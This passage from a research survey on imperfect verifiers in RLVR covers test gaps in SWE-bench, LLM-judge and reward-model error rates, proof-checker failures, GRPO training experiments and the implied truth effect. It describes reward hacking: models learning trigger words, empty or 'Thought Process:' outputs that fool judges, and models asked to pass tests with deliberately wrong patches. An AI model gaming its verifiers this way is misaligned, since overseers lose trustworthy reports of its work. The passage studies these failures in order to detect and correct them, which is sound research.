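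The most heavily audited tests are in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. A model writes a patch for each issue, and the benchmark runs tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *SWE-ABS* that such tests can confirm one known patch but were not meant to tell right patches from wrong ones in general. In one issue, the software has to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. Their test tries only a password that is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

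Yu and colleagues had a language model write plausible but wrong patches, then write extra tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches from 30 leading agents, or 19.8 percent. The top agent fell to fifth place as its score dropped from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. The earlier *UTBoost* (2025) found only 169 wrong patches that the same benchmark had passed. Its count was lower mostly because it examined fewer gaps in the tests. It strengthened the tests for 10 of the 500 issues, while Yu and colleagues did so for about half.

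Other estimates vary widely. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8 percent of passing patches were incorrect. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that 29.6 percent of passing patches behaved differently from the developers' fix. *TestJack* (2026) audited every passing run on several coding benchmarks and, according to Rajan's *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), rejected 34.4 percent of 4,487 runs.

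Much of this disagreement is about what counts as wrong, because a patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be valid. On a newer benchmark called DeepSWE, *TestJack* rejected 43.5 percent of passing runs. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches on the same benchmark and found that 542, or 40 percent, gave a different result from the reference on something the task explicitly required. After several rounds of review by language models, Rajan confirmed only 12 of the 1,344 as wrong, or 0.9 percent. The two audits covered different models and runs. They found differences at similar rates, but their final figures were almost fifty times apart. Rajan calls the 0.9 percent a lower bound, and *TestJack*'s figure may include valid alternatives, so the true rate could be almost anywhere between them.

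The same problem affects data already used for training. Rajan checked 873 patches from the training set of an open coding agent, all kept because they passed their tests. On cases described in the issue, 19.4 percent of the patches gave a different result from the correct fix. One model classified 6.9 percent as actually wrong, and adding a second model's review widened the estimate to between 6.4 and 10.5 percent, but no person labelled any of the patches. One of the wrong patches removed security checks from a service that issues login tokens.

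#### Deliberately wrong patches

Audits of passing patches measure how often wrong work gets through. Rajan also measured how often a model could pass the tests without solving the issue when asked to do so. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4 percent of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on an average of 57.8 percent over three runs, or 32 percent when it could not see part of the correct fix. The tests were the same each time, so the success rate depends on the model writing the patches as much as on the tests. Counting only patches that failed on a case mentioned in the issue, the rates were 8.2 percent for Sonnet 4 and 21.8 percent for Sonnet 5.5.

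Rajan's first version gave a figure of 28.6 percent for Sonnet 4, and Gupta and Joshi's survey relies on that version. Rajan lowered the figure after comparing the supposedly wrong patches with the correct fixes and finding that the attacker had written the correct fix on three of the 14 tasks that had looked vulnerable.

Wrong patches can still pass after a benchmark's tests are repaired. SWE-bench Pro's maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks in this harder benchmark. Rajan's attacker still got a wrong patch past the tests on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version. It also succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark with tests written from scratch. A more persistent attack failed on all 61 tasks in a scientific set whose graders check numerical results and proofs.

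Tests can also be too strict, especially when a language model writes them. Rajan had a model write new tests to block the wrong patches, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result also rejected the correct patch. Some human-written tests have the same fault. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that rejected correct solutions.

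### LLM judges and reward models

An LLM judge can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle, but it also approves more wrong answers than a rule-based checker does. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, in which a rule-based checker approved none of the wrong answers and rejected 10.4 percent of the correct ones, while an LLM judge approved 33.6 percent and rejected 16.2 percent. Judges also err towards approval outside mathematics. When a weak judge marked science answers against a list of criteria, it wrongly credited 19.8 percent and wrongly refused 4.4 percent.

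A reward model can reject correct outputs more often than it approves wrong ones. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) tested AceMath-7B-RM on about 1,500 solutions to school maths problems, half of which they had made wrong by altering numbers. The model approved only 2.0 percent of the wrong solutions but rejected 39.2 percent of the correct ones. Altered numbers may be easier to spot than models' real mistakes. Reward models also produce scores rather than verdicts, so some of the strictness may come from where the experimenters set the pass mark. Another reward model, given the same test, approved 21.6 percent of wrong solutions, and a third reward model approved 53 percent of programs with planted bugs.

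The table lists these results alongside two from *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. The last column gives the evidence ratio from the theory above, which shows how much an approval improves the odds that an output is correct.

| Verifier and test set | Wrong outputs approved | Correct outputs rejected | Evidence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | No wrong approvals in the sample |
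| AceMath-7B-RM, school maths | 2.0% | 39.2% | 30 |
| Public unit tests, CodeContests | 8.7% | 0% | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model, school maths | 21.6% | 32.4% | 3.1 |
| LLM judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 2.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, programs | 53% | 23.3% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B checking its own answers, olympiad problems | 87.5% | About 0.5% | 1.1 |

The test sets differ, so these results are not a ranking. The public unit tests have no false rejections because the audit counts an output as correct only if it passes them. Verifiers with similar overall accuracy can still differ greatly in how strongly their approval indicates a right answer. On equal numbers of right and wrong answers, AceMath would be 79 percent accurate and the LLM judge 75 percent, but an approval from AceMath is about twelve times as strong a sign that the answer is right.

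The last row describes a model that checked its own work for errors. When it reported an error, it was right 96 percent of the time, but it missed nearly nine in ten of its wrong answers. The published rates imply that about 50 percent of all its answers were wrong, compared with 46 percent of those it approved, so a report of "no errors found" only slightly lowered the chance that an answer was wrong.

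Developers often use a judge as a second opinion on answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. When Huang and colleagues tried this with a small model on one of their maths collections, false rejections fell from 6.5 to 3.2 percent of correct answers, but the share of approved answers that were wrong rose from 0.5 to 1.4 percent. A judge's precision on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how well it will do in this role. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a precision of at least 0.98 on each full collection, but averaged about 0.84 on the answers that the rule-based checker had rejected.

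In Rajan's audit, one judge had to decide whether a new test would block a known wrong patch, and about half of its approvals were wrong. Running the tests settled 61 of these approvals, of which 31 were correct. In one version of the experiment, the judge marked 7 of 8 vulnerable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

#### Answers written to fool a judge

All the rates in the table come from genuine attempts or simple alterations of them. Verifiers can do far worse on text written to fool them. Huang and colleagues gave 16 model-based verifiers answers that contained no solution. The verifiers approved between zero and 78 percent of these answers, depending on the verifier and the kind of attack. Larger models were usually harder to fool, though some large models specialised in mathematics remained vulnerable. Two verifiers that give a verdict without first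 writing out their reasoning approved at most about 1 percent of the answers in the main comparisons.

An ordinary accuracy audit can miss a verifier's vulnerability to attacks. After Huang and colleagues trained a small judge on labelled answers, its precision on the hard cases rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. But one kind of attack fooled it 35 percent of the time, up from 22 percent before the training.

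### Proof checkers

A proof that Lean approves is almost certainly correct, but only as a proof of the formal statement. Gupta and Joshi report that Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman audited five benchmarks of theorems written in Lean, recorded 4,833 findings and proved 398 of them mechanically. Some statements were vacuous. For instance, a theorem about a number that is both greater than 5 and less than 3 is true whatever it concludes, because no such number exists. A model that proves it gets credit without doing the intended mathematics. Other statements could not be proved, which made models look worse than they were.

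The risk of false approval is greater when a model also writes the formal statement. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates an answer into Lean and then tries to prove it, and only 84.5 percent of the answers it approved were correct. It probably approved the other 15.5 percent because it mistranslated them, not because Lean failed.

The software around Lean can also fail. In one of Rajan's attacks, a benchmark accepted a proof that Lean's core checker had not properly checked. Rechecking a proof on an independent setup protects against this kind of failure, but not against a wrong theorem statement.

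Lean's approval is most reliable when independent setups have checked the proof and the formal statement is short enough for mathematicians to compare with the original problem. In that case, nobody has to read the proof, however long it is.

### When the generator changes

An audit measures how a verifier treats one set of outputs, so its results can go out of date when a better model starts producing them. For example, the catch rate of the verifier mentioned earlier fell from 68 to 17 percent. Even if that verifier had never rejected a correct answer, its evidence ratio would have dropped from about 3.1 to 1.2. It also rejected far more correct answers to hard problems, 49 percent in the hardest quarter compared with 0.6 percent in the easiest.

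Rule-based checkers also get worse with stronger generators, but by rejecting more correct answers. Huang and colleagues found that one checker accepted an average of 92% of the correct answers from two reasoning models, and a higher share from weaker models. They attribute this to the harder problems that only strong models solve, which tend to have answers in more complicated forms. If a developer audits a judge and a rule-based checker only once, on an old model's answers, the judge may later approve too many wrong answers and the checker may reject too many correct ones.

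Gupta and Joshi suspect that audits on fixed outputs understate how often a model in training produces wrong answers that its verifier approves. They found no direct measurement of this during reinforcement learning. They recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

### When several verifiers agree

Finding out whether verifiers make the same mistakes requires giving them all the same outputs and comparing their errors answer by answer, rather than auditing each one alone. The earlier finding that nine leading judges are worth about two independent ones comes from Kohli, who made this kind of comparison. If each judge approves a third of wrong answers, nine judges with independent errors would all approve about one wrong answer in 20,000. Two such judges would both approve about one in nine.

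In Kohli's study, more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the real panel and nine independent judges. In another study, a method that tries to correct for whatever misleads several judges at once beat majority voting on most benchmarks. Neither study tested its methods in training.

A single checker's mistakes also cluster. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between an answer checker's failures on eight responses to the same problem, though the problem's difficulty may explain some of this. A checker that wrongly rejects one correct response is therefore likely to reject others like it, so generating more responses protects against its errors less than the average error rate suggests.

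## Training experiments: what wrong approvals teach a model

An audit measures a verifier's mistakes on a fixed set of outputs. In training, the model changes in response to each verdict, so one mistake can affect everything the model writes later. The fair comparison is between the trained model and the same model before training, since the earlier model is what a developer without a verifier would have. By that measure, training with a faulty verifier usually still improves the model, though less than training with a good one. The exceptions come mainly from errors that the model can learn to trigger.

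### How training uses a verdict

Most RLVR experiments use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes a group of responses to one problem, usually between 4 and 16, and the verifier rewards each with 1 or 0. As Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rate or Fate?*, the algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards to get the response's "advantage". It then adjusts the model to make responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

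Suppose two of eight responses are correct and the verifier makes no mistakes. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If the verifier also approves one of the wrong responses, all three approved responses have an advantage of 1.29. The algorithm then reinforces the wrong response as strongly as each correct one, and reinforces the correct ones less than before.

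If all eight responses to a problem get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The model therefore learns nothing from a verifier that approves everything or from one that rejects everything.

### Why random errors should cost the same in either direction

Suppose the verifier's errors depend only on whether a response is correct, and not on its wording, format or subject. As before, F is the false-acceptance rate and R is the false-rejection rate. Let r* be the reward a perfect verifier would give, which is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi write the average reward for a response as:

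F + (1 − F − R) × r*

A wrong response earns F on average, and a correct one earns 1 − R. The term in brackets is the Youden index, J. The average reward for the whole group is F plus J times the group's average true reward. Subtracting that from the response's own reward leaves:

J × (r* − the group's average true reward)

The constant F cancels out, leaving the signal a perfect verifier would give, multiplied by J. If F is 0.1 and R is 0.4, wrong responses earn 0.1 on average and correct ones earn 0.6. If the two rates are swapped, wrong responses earn 0.4 and correct ones earn 0.9. The difference is 0.5 in both cases, so under this model false acceptances and false rejections should do equal harm.

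Rad and colleagues predict that the verifier's errors slow training down but don't change where it ends, as long as J is above zero. At a J of 0.5, training should need roughly twice as many steps. At zero the model should stop improving, and below zero it should get worse.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards brings back some asymmetry between false acceptances and false rejections. Rad and colleagues show that the average gap between the advantages of correct and wrong responses is J divided by this standard deviation. The standard deviation is largest when the verifier approves about half of all responses, so for a given J the gap is smallest there. On a problem that the model gets right 10 percent of the time, a verifier with F at 0.1 and R at 0.4 approves 15 percent of responses, and the gap is 1.40. With the rates swapped, it approves 45 percent and the gap is 1.01, so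 false acceptances slow learning more. On a problem that the model gets right 90 percent of the time, the two gaps are reversed and false rejections slow learning more.

### Tests with random errors

Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems. They randomly flipped the verdicts of a full set of tests at rates they chose. The table shows the share of new problems that the model solved on the first attempt, averaged over five runs.

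| J | Wrong programs approved | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted whether the model improved, but the gains differed between the two settings with a J of 0.3. The model gained 3.2 points when the verifier made only false rejections and 1.8 points when it made only false acceptances.

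The effect of the standard deviation explains this difference better than the predictions about late training that Rad and colleagues connect it to. Those predictions imply that a model eliminates its last mistakes faster when the verifier never rejects a correct answer, which is the opposite of what the experiment found. This model solved only about a fifth of the problems even after training with a perfect verifier, and false acceptances should do more harm when most answers are wrong. A model that started out answering most problems correctly might show the reverse, so the experiment doesn't establish that false acceptances are generally worse than false rejections.

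Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested 25 combinations of the two error rates, with each rate between 5 and 50 percent. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed. The table gives each run's highest score on 90 separate problems. For runs trained with correct verdicts, the highest score averaged 0.900.

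| Correct results rejected | 5% of wrong results approved | 15% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| 15% | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
| 40% | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.823 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.781 |

The table contains ten pairs of settings in which the rates of false acceptance and false rejection are swapped. The setting with more false acceptances scored lower in six pairs and higher in three, and one pair tied. These results are not evidence that false acceptances do more harm, because the design could not detect such a difference, as Plesner and colleagues explain. For each group of responses, the program made two random draws. One could turn every pass in the group into a failure, and the other could turn every failure into a pass. If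 only one of these happened, all the responses got the same reward and the model learned nothing from them. If both happened, every verdict was reversed. Swapping the two rates leaves the chance of each outcome the same.

The differences within the pairs must therefore be almost entirely chance. One pair scored 0.860 and 0.886, which gives an idea of how much single runs vary, and nearly every setting had only one run. Plesner and colleagues conclude that their swapped settings do not establish a general preference for one kind of error over the other.

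Their other runs show that errors at the same rate can do different amounts of damage. The model's best score averaged 0.891 when they reversed all the verdicts in 10 percent of groups, and 0.864 when they reversed the verdicts on 10 percent of individual responses. Reversing a whole group occasionally trains the model in exactly the wrong direction, but the other groups outweigh it. Reversing individual verdicts scores wrong answers above right ones in many more groups.

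Random errors can also do lasting damage when developers can't fix it by training for longer. Gupta and Joshi describe tests by El Mansouri and colleagues, who trained models for a fixed number of passes through the data, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Random errors lowered final accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Other training settings may explain some of the largest losses. But Rad and colleagues' own analysis shows that training with such a penalty settles at a point that depends on J, so extra steps may not close the gap. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent of questions had reversed rewards, even though J was 0.4.

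Gupta and Joshi report a puzzling exception, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the MATH-500 benchmark from random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about why, but one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen many of the test problems. When given the first 60 percent of each problem's text, it could reproduce the rest for more than half of them. This matters for the field because 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model.

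### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The asymmetry is clearer when a verifier's mistakes depend on something the model can control. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, two small models learned to add and subtract decimals, in problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers perfectly, so the experimenters could add errors of their choice to its verdicts and still track the models' true accuracy. Both models began at about 20 percent accuracy.

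Random errors mostly delayed learning. The experimenters then made the verifier approve any response that contained a chosen word, whether or not the sum was right. Gupta and Joshi's summary reports 85.6 percent accuracy after training with a perfect verifier, 64.3 percent when the verifier approved every response containing "Certainly", and 0.6 percent when the word was "python". The last figure is far below the model's accuracy without any training.

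The two words had different effects because of what the model wrote after them. A model could get approval by opening with "Certainly" and then doing the sum as usual. When it used "python" to get approval, it started writing computer code, followed by a made-up number where the program's output would go. In one example, it gave −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637.

The "Certainly" model stopped improving for a different reason. Once nearly every response contained the word and so earned a reward of 1, the advantages shrank to zero, which left the model no training signal.

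The experimenters repeated the test with many three-token phrases. Two things largely predicted the outcome: how often the phrase appeared before training, and whether responses containing it tended to be better or worse than the model's average, as judged by a perfect verifier. They call the second quantity the "conditional advantage".

| | Responses with the phrase are better than average | Responses with the phrase are worse than average |
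|---|---|---|
| **Phrase is common at the start** | Accuracy stops improving too early | Accuracy collapses |
| **Phrase is rare at the start** | The phrase spreads, and accuracy stops improving too early | The phrase usually dies out and has little effect |

Whether the model learns to exploit a phrase also depends on how reliably the phrase earns wrong approvals. Gupta and Joshi report that the model did not exploit a word that earned a wrong approval only half the time, because using it brought too little advantage.

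False rejections that depended on a feature of the response were much less harmful. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. At first the models earned almost no reward. The Qwen model then learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to insert repeated words that caused errors in the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual.

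Training tends to remove false rejections and make false acceptances more common. A model can avoid a false rejection by changing the feature of its answer that triggered it, as long as the answer stays correct, but it can gain a false acceptance just by including a feature that the verifier wrongly approves. Training can't remove false rejections if the verifier rejects every answer on a subject, because the model then has no way to learn that subject.

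The formula with J fails here because it treats the error rates as fixed. When the verifier accepted any number close enough to the right one, the false-acceptance rate rose to nearly 100 percent within about 50 steps. With no false rejections, J equals 1 − F, so J fell almost to zero. A low false-acceptance rate measured before training may only mean that the model has not yet found what triggers false approvals.

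### Collapse with real judges and reward models

The errors in those experiments were artificial, but models have found similar weaknesses in real verifiers. Researchers had already seen the problem before RLVR, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward model's scores. Models eventually over-optimise the score, which keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure gets worse. Gupta and Joshi argue that the new element in RLVR is that developers often treat the verifier as exact.

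Their survey includes several cases in which training against an LLM judge collapsed. One judge tended to approve responses that sounded like the start of an explanation. After a model was trained against it, 94 percent of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". Another judge approved some empty responses. Five of ten training runs against it on maths problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty outputs. The other five did not collapse, so luck seems to play a part in whether a model finds a judge's weakness. In a third case, the reward came from a model that scores reasoning steps, and accuracy on school maths problems fell from 71 to 31 percent.

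Better judges reduce the risk. Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.704. It fell to 0.652 by the end of training, still well above the starting score of 0.487, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges approved more than 90 percent of correct results, but the smaller one's approvals were less reliable. Each judge was tested in only one training run, and they differ in more than their false-acceptance rates.

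Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which judges that were at most 81 percent accurate made a model worse, while judges that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it. These thresholds are only a rough guide, because the audits showed that an accurate judge can still be easy to fool.

Developers can train a judge to resist known tricks. In the experiments with empty outputs, this training cut average false acceptances per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen across two sets of problems. A new search still found tricks that fooled the improved judges 9 to 31 percent of the time.

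### Leaky tests that did little damage

Some verifiers approve many wrong answers without giving the model anything it can easily exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared two sets of unit tests for the same 250 MBPP problems. The original set has about three tests per problem and lets many faulty programs through, while the stricter set has about 105. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with each set, using five runs of 400 steps, then scored both versions with the strict tests on 292 new problems.

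During training, the reward rate was 8.4 percentage points higher with the original tests than with the strict ones. On the new problems, though, the model trained with strict tests scored only 0.2 points higher (90 percent confidence interval −0.4 to 0.7). Zhang had decided in advance to count a difference of up to 1.5 points as minor.

One reason is that some of the programs counted as wrong had no real bugs. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the strict ones. About 48 percent (give or take roughly 12 points) contained real bugs. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faulty strict tests, invalid inputs or time limits.

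The real bugs also had little in common that a model could learn to repeat. On the problem with the most bugs, all 55 faulty programs were different. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake, and the tests used in training neither corrected them nor made them more frequent. Wrong programs made up 14.5 percent of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last, counting every program that failed the strict tests.

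A loss of 0.7 points would still be about a quarter of the benefit of training, since the model improved by less than 3 points even with the strict tests. The models were also small and the training short, and a more capable model trained for longer might learn shortcuts that these did not. On new problems whose original tests were leaky, the model trained with strict tests did 1.6 points better. This hints at damage, but a few problems accounted for most of the difference, and it did not clearly recur in two other model families.

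Zhang's method can find weak tests before training, using little compute. The untrained model writes 16 programs for each problem, and each program is run on both the training tests and the strict tests. Problems on which the two sets disagreed more tended to produce more wrongly rewarded programs later, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On flagged problems, 46 percent of rewarded programs failed the strict tests, compared with 2 percent on the others. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the tests for the 18 worst problems would remove about half of the wrong rewards. The method requires a stricter set of tests, which many projects don't have.

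### Why rising rewards can't reveal the problem

Developers usually watch the average reward during training and hope that a rise means the model is improving. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that developers cannot, in general, tell from this record whether the verifier is approving wrong answers.

The proof compares a situation in which every response the verifier approves is correct with one in which some approved responses are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the model receives the same updates and produces the same responses. Every number the developer can log, including the model's internal parameters, also follows the same pattern. A monitor that relies only on this record will therefore raise the alarm equally often in both.

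Knowing that some approved answers are wrong does not help either, because the record doesn't show which ones. No method based on the record alone can therefore guarantee to reduce wrong approved answers without also reducing correct ones. If someone swapped the labels "correct" and "wrong" among the approved answers, the record would stay the same, so the method would make the same changes to the model. Changes that had reduced wrong answers would now reduce correct ones.

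Despite the proof, someone may still be able to detect the problem using information that the verifier did not supply. An engineer who reads the responses and knows how to solve the task has such information. A second judge may also provide some, although it may miss the same errors as the first.

### Correcting training with audited answers

Moya and colleagues use such outside information to correct the training. A trusted auditor labels some of the approved responses as correct or wrong, and the algorithm then makes the wrong ones less likely. Doing only this can also make correct responses less likely, because correct and wrong responses often share features.

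Their solution uses the fact that, if the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the chance of approval is the chance of a correct response plus the chance of a wrong one that gets approved. The algorithm finds a change to the model that would reduce the wrong responses, then removes the part of that change that would alter the total chance of approval. Any small amount of probability that the correction takes from wrong approved responses must therefore go to correct ones. The correction also has to be strong enough to outweigh the ordinary rewards, which still push the model towards anything the verifier approves.

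The experiment used a small Qwen model that had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and the others wrong, so the model could earn a reward by copying it. Before this reward-based training, the model had learned from examples, of which 30 percent were correct, 30 percent copied the hint and 40 percent failed the verifier's check.

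| Training method | Approved by the verifier | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Correction, auditing a quarter of approved responses | – | 95.2% |
| Correction, auditing every approved response | – | 97.2% |

The average reward under ordinary training looked almost perfect, even though the model had nearly stopped solving the task. Auditing a quarter of the approved responses worked nearly as well as auditing all of them.

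That saving may not carry over to harder tasks. Here, nearly all the wrong approvals came from one trick, so a few labelled examples represented the rest well. If every faulty program has a different bug, as in Zhang's experiment, labelling some of them may provide little information about the others. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the labels are accurate and cover every kind of wrong approval. For real software, each label could take an engineer a long time.

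Moya and colleagues' simulations also suggest that audits are most useful early. When 10 percent of the approved responses were wrong at the start, ordinary training still made the model more accurate. With 30 percent, accuracy rose and then fell, and with 50 percent it fell throughout. Wrong responses affect each update in proportion to their share of the approved ones, so training on them can increase that share in later updates.

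A simpler approach is to use a perfect verifier for some of the training steps. In the arithmetic experiments described earlier, using one every tenth step mostly restored progress where accuracy had stopped improving. Where accuracy had collapsed, using it every tenth step was not enough, but every second step was. The models usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers. This method needs perfect verdicts for 10 to 50 percent of the steps, which is expensive if people have to provide them.

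Other corrections use estimates of the verifier's error rates to adjust the rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that one such method raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when a checker rejected correct answers because of their format. The method gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points with a real checker, and nobody has tested it against false acceptances that a model can exploit. No remedy in their survey has been shown to handle three kinds of error at once: random errors, errors tied to a feature of the response, and errors that a model can exploit.

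### Learning only from rejections

If a verifier's rejections are reliable and its approvals are not, a training method can use only the rejections. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* describes such a method, NOPO, which makes rejected responses less likely and never directly rewards approved ones.

Lowering the chance of one bad answer may simply lead the model to produce another, because it doesn't indicate what a better answer would be. NOPO has two safeguards against this. It weakens the push against a rejected response once the model is less likely to write that response than the original model was. It also multiplies the push by the share of responses in the group that passed, treating approvals as a sign that the model has plausible alternatives. If half the responses passed, NOPO applies half the full push, and if none passed, it makes no change.

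The table shows how reliable the verdicts were for Qwen3-4B before training, and the share of problems that each version of the model solved in at least one of 16 attempts. The verifiers were public example tests for the three coding benchmarks, a check of basic constraints for the ZebraLogic puzzles, and the model's own search for errors on the olympiad problems.

| Benchmark | Rejections that were right | Approvals that were wrong | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
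|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 100% | 21% | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 100% | 24% | 34.4% | 36.2% | 39.6% |
| TACO | 100% | 65% | 13.6% | 15.9% | 19.5% |
| ZebraLogic | 100% | 73% | 71.3% | 74.4% | 79.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 96% | 46% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 75.3% |

As in the audits, the 100 percent figures are true by definition. NOPO did better than GRPO on every benchmark in the table. Its advantage was smallest on the olympiad problems, where the model missed most of its own mistakes, so NOPO had few rejections to learn from. With the larger Qwen3-8B, GRPO did slightly better than NOPO on the olympiad problems.

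GRPO does better than NOPO when the model has only one attempt. On CodeContests, GRPO raised first-attempt accuracy from 25.0 to 37.2 percent, while NOPO raised it only to 26.9 percent. With 512 attempts, the model trained with NOPO solved 67.0 percent of the problems. The one trained with GRPO solved 48.5 percent, less than the 51.1 percent solved before training. GRPO steers the model toward the kinds of answer that have already passed, which leaves it with a narrower range of answers than NOPO does.

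For someone who wants a single answer, training on the approvals was worthwhile even though a fifth of them were wrong at the start. NOPO's wider range of attempts helps only someone who can recognise the correct one among hundreds. The published scores count a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, which assumes the user can identify that attempt. A user with only the public tests would have to distinguish correct programs from wrong ones that also pass.

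## Survey experiments: how labels on some items change trust in the rest

Unlike a model in training, which gets a verdict on every response, people who read the news get verdicts on only some stories. Fact-checkers put warnings on some false posts and leave everything else unmarked, whether or not they have checked it. This can lead to the implied truth effect, in which readers trust unmarked posts more because others carry warnings. Researchers first tested for this effect with news headlines and later with labels for AI-generated images. Unmarked items often gain some credibility, but the gain is usually small, and several experiments found none.

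### Why a missing warning is evidence

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed that even a perfectly rational reader would trust unmarked headlines more when others carry warnings. The reader in their model starts with beliefs about how likely a headline is to be true, how likely fact-checkers are to have checked it, and how often fact-checkers make mistakes. The reader then uses Bayes' rule to update how likely the headline is to be true, based on whether it carries a warning.

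Suppose a reader thinks that half of all headlines are true, that fact-checkers check half of all headlines, and that 10 percent of their verdicts are wrong, whether the headline is true or false. Out of 100 true and 100 false headlines, the fact-checkers would check 50 of each and put warnings on 45 of the false ones and 5 of the true ones. That leaves 95 true and 55 false headlines without a warning, so the reader should now think an unmarked headline has a 63 percent chance of being true, up from 50 percent.

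With π for the prior belief, k for the chance of a check and e for the error rate, the new belief is:

π(1 − ke) / [π(1 − ke) + (1 − π)(1 − k(1 − e))]

This is higher than π whenever fact-checkers check any headlines and are right more often than wrong. It rises with the share of headlines that the reader thinks are checked. In the example, belief in an unmarked headline would be 51 percent if the reader thought that fact-checkers covered 5 percent of headlines, 74 percent if the reader thought they covered 75 percent, and 90 percent if the reader thought they covered all of them.

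A reader with accurate beliefs about the fact-checkers still benefits from the warnings. Belief in the 45 false headlines with warnings drops to 10 percent, which outweighs the rise for the other 55, so average belief in false headlines falls from 50 to 39 percent. Warnings can have the opposite effect when readers overestimate how much the fact-checkers cover. If the fact-checkers check only 5 percent of headlines but the same reader still assumes they check half, fewer than 5 of the 100 false headlines get a warning, and average belief in false headlines rises to 61 percent. With these numbers, warnings increase belief in false headlines unless at least a quarter of them carry one.

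If headlines that pass the check are tagged "TRUE", readers no longer have a reason to believe unmarked headlines more. In the example, 45 true headlines and 5 false ones would get the tag. Only the 100 unchecked headlines, half of them true, would stay unmarked, so belief in them would stay at 50 percent. This works only if the fact-checkers' choice of which headlines to check is unrelated to whether they are true. The tags also make the 5 wrong approvals explicit, which would raise belief in those headlines from 63 to 90 percent. Average belief in false headlines would still fall further, from 39 to 34 percent.

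### Warnings on news headlines

Pennycook and colleagues tested these predictions in 2017 with 5,271 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each participant rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false political headlines, formatted as Facebook posts. In the treatment group, six of the false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election.

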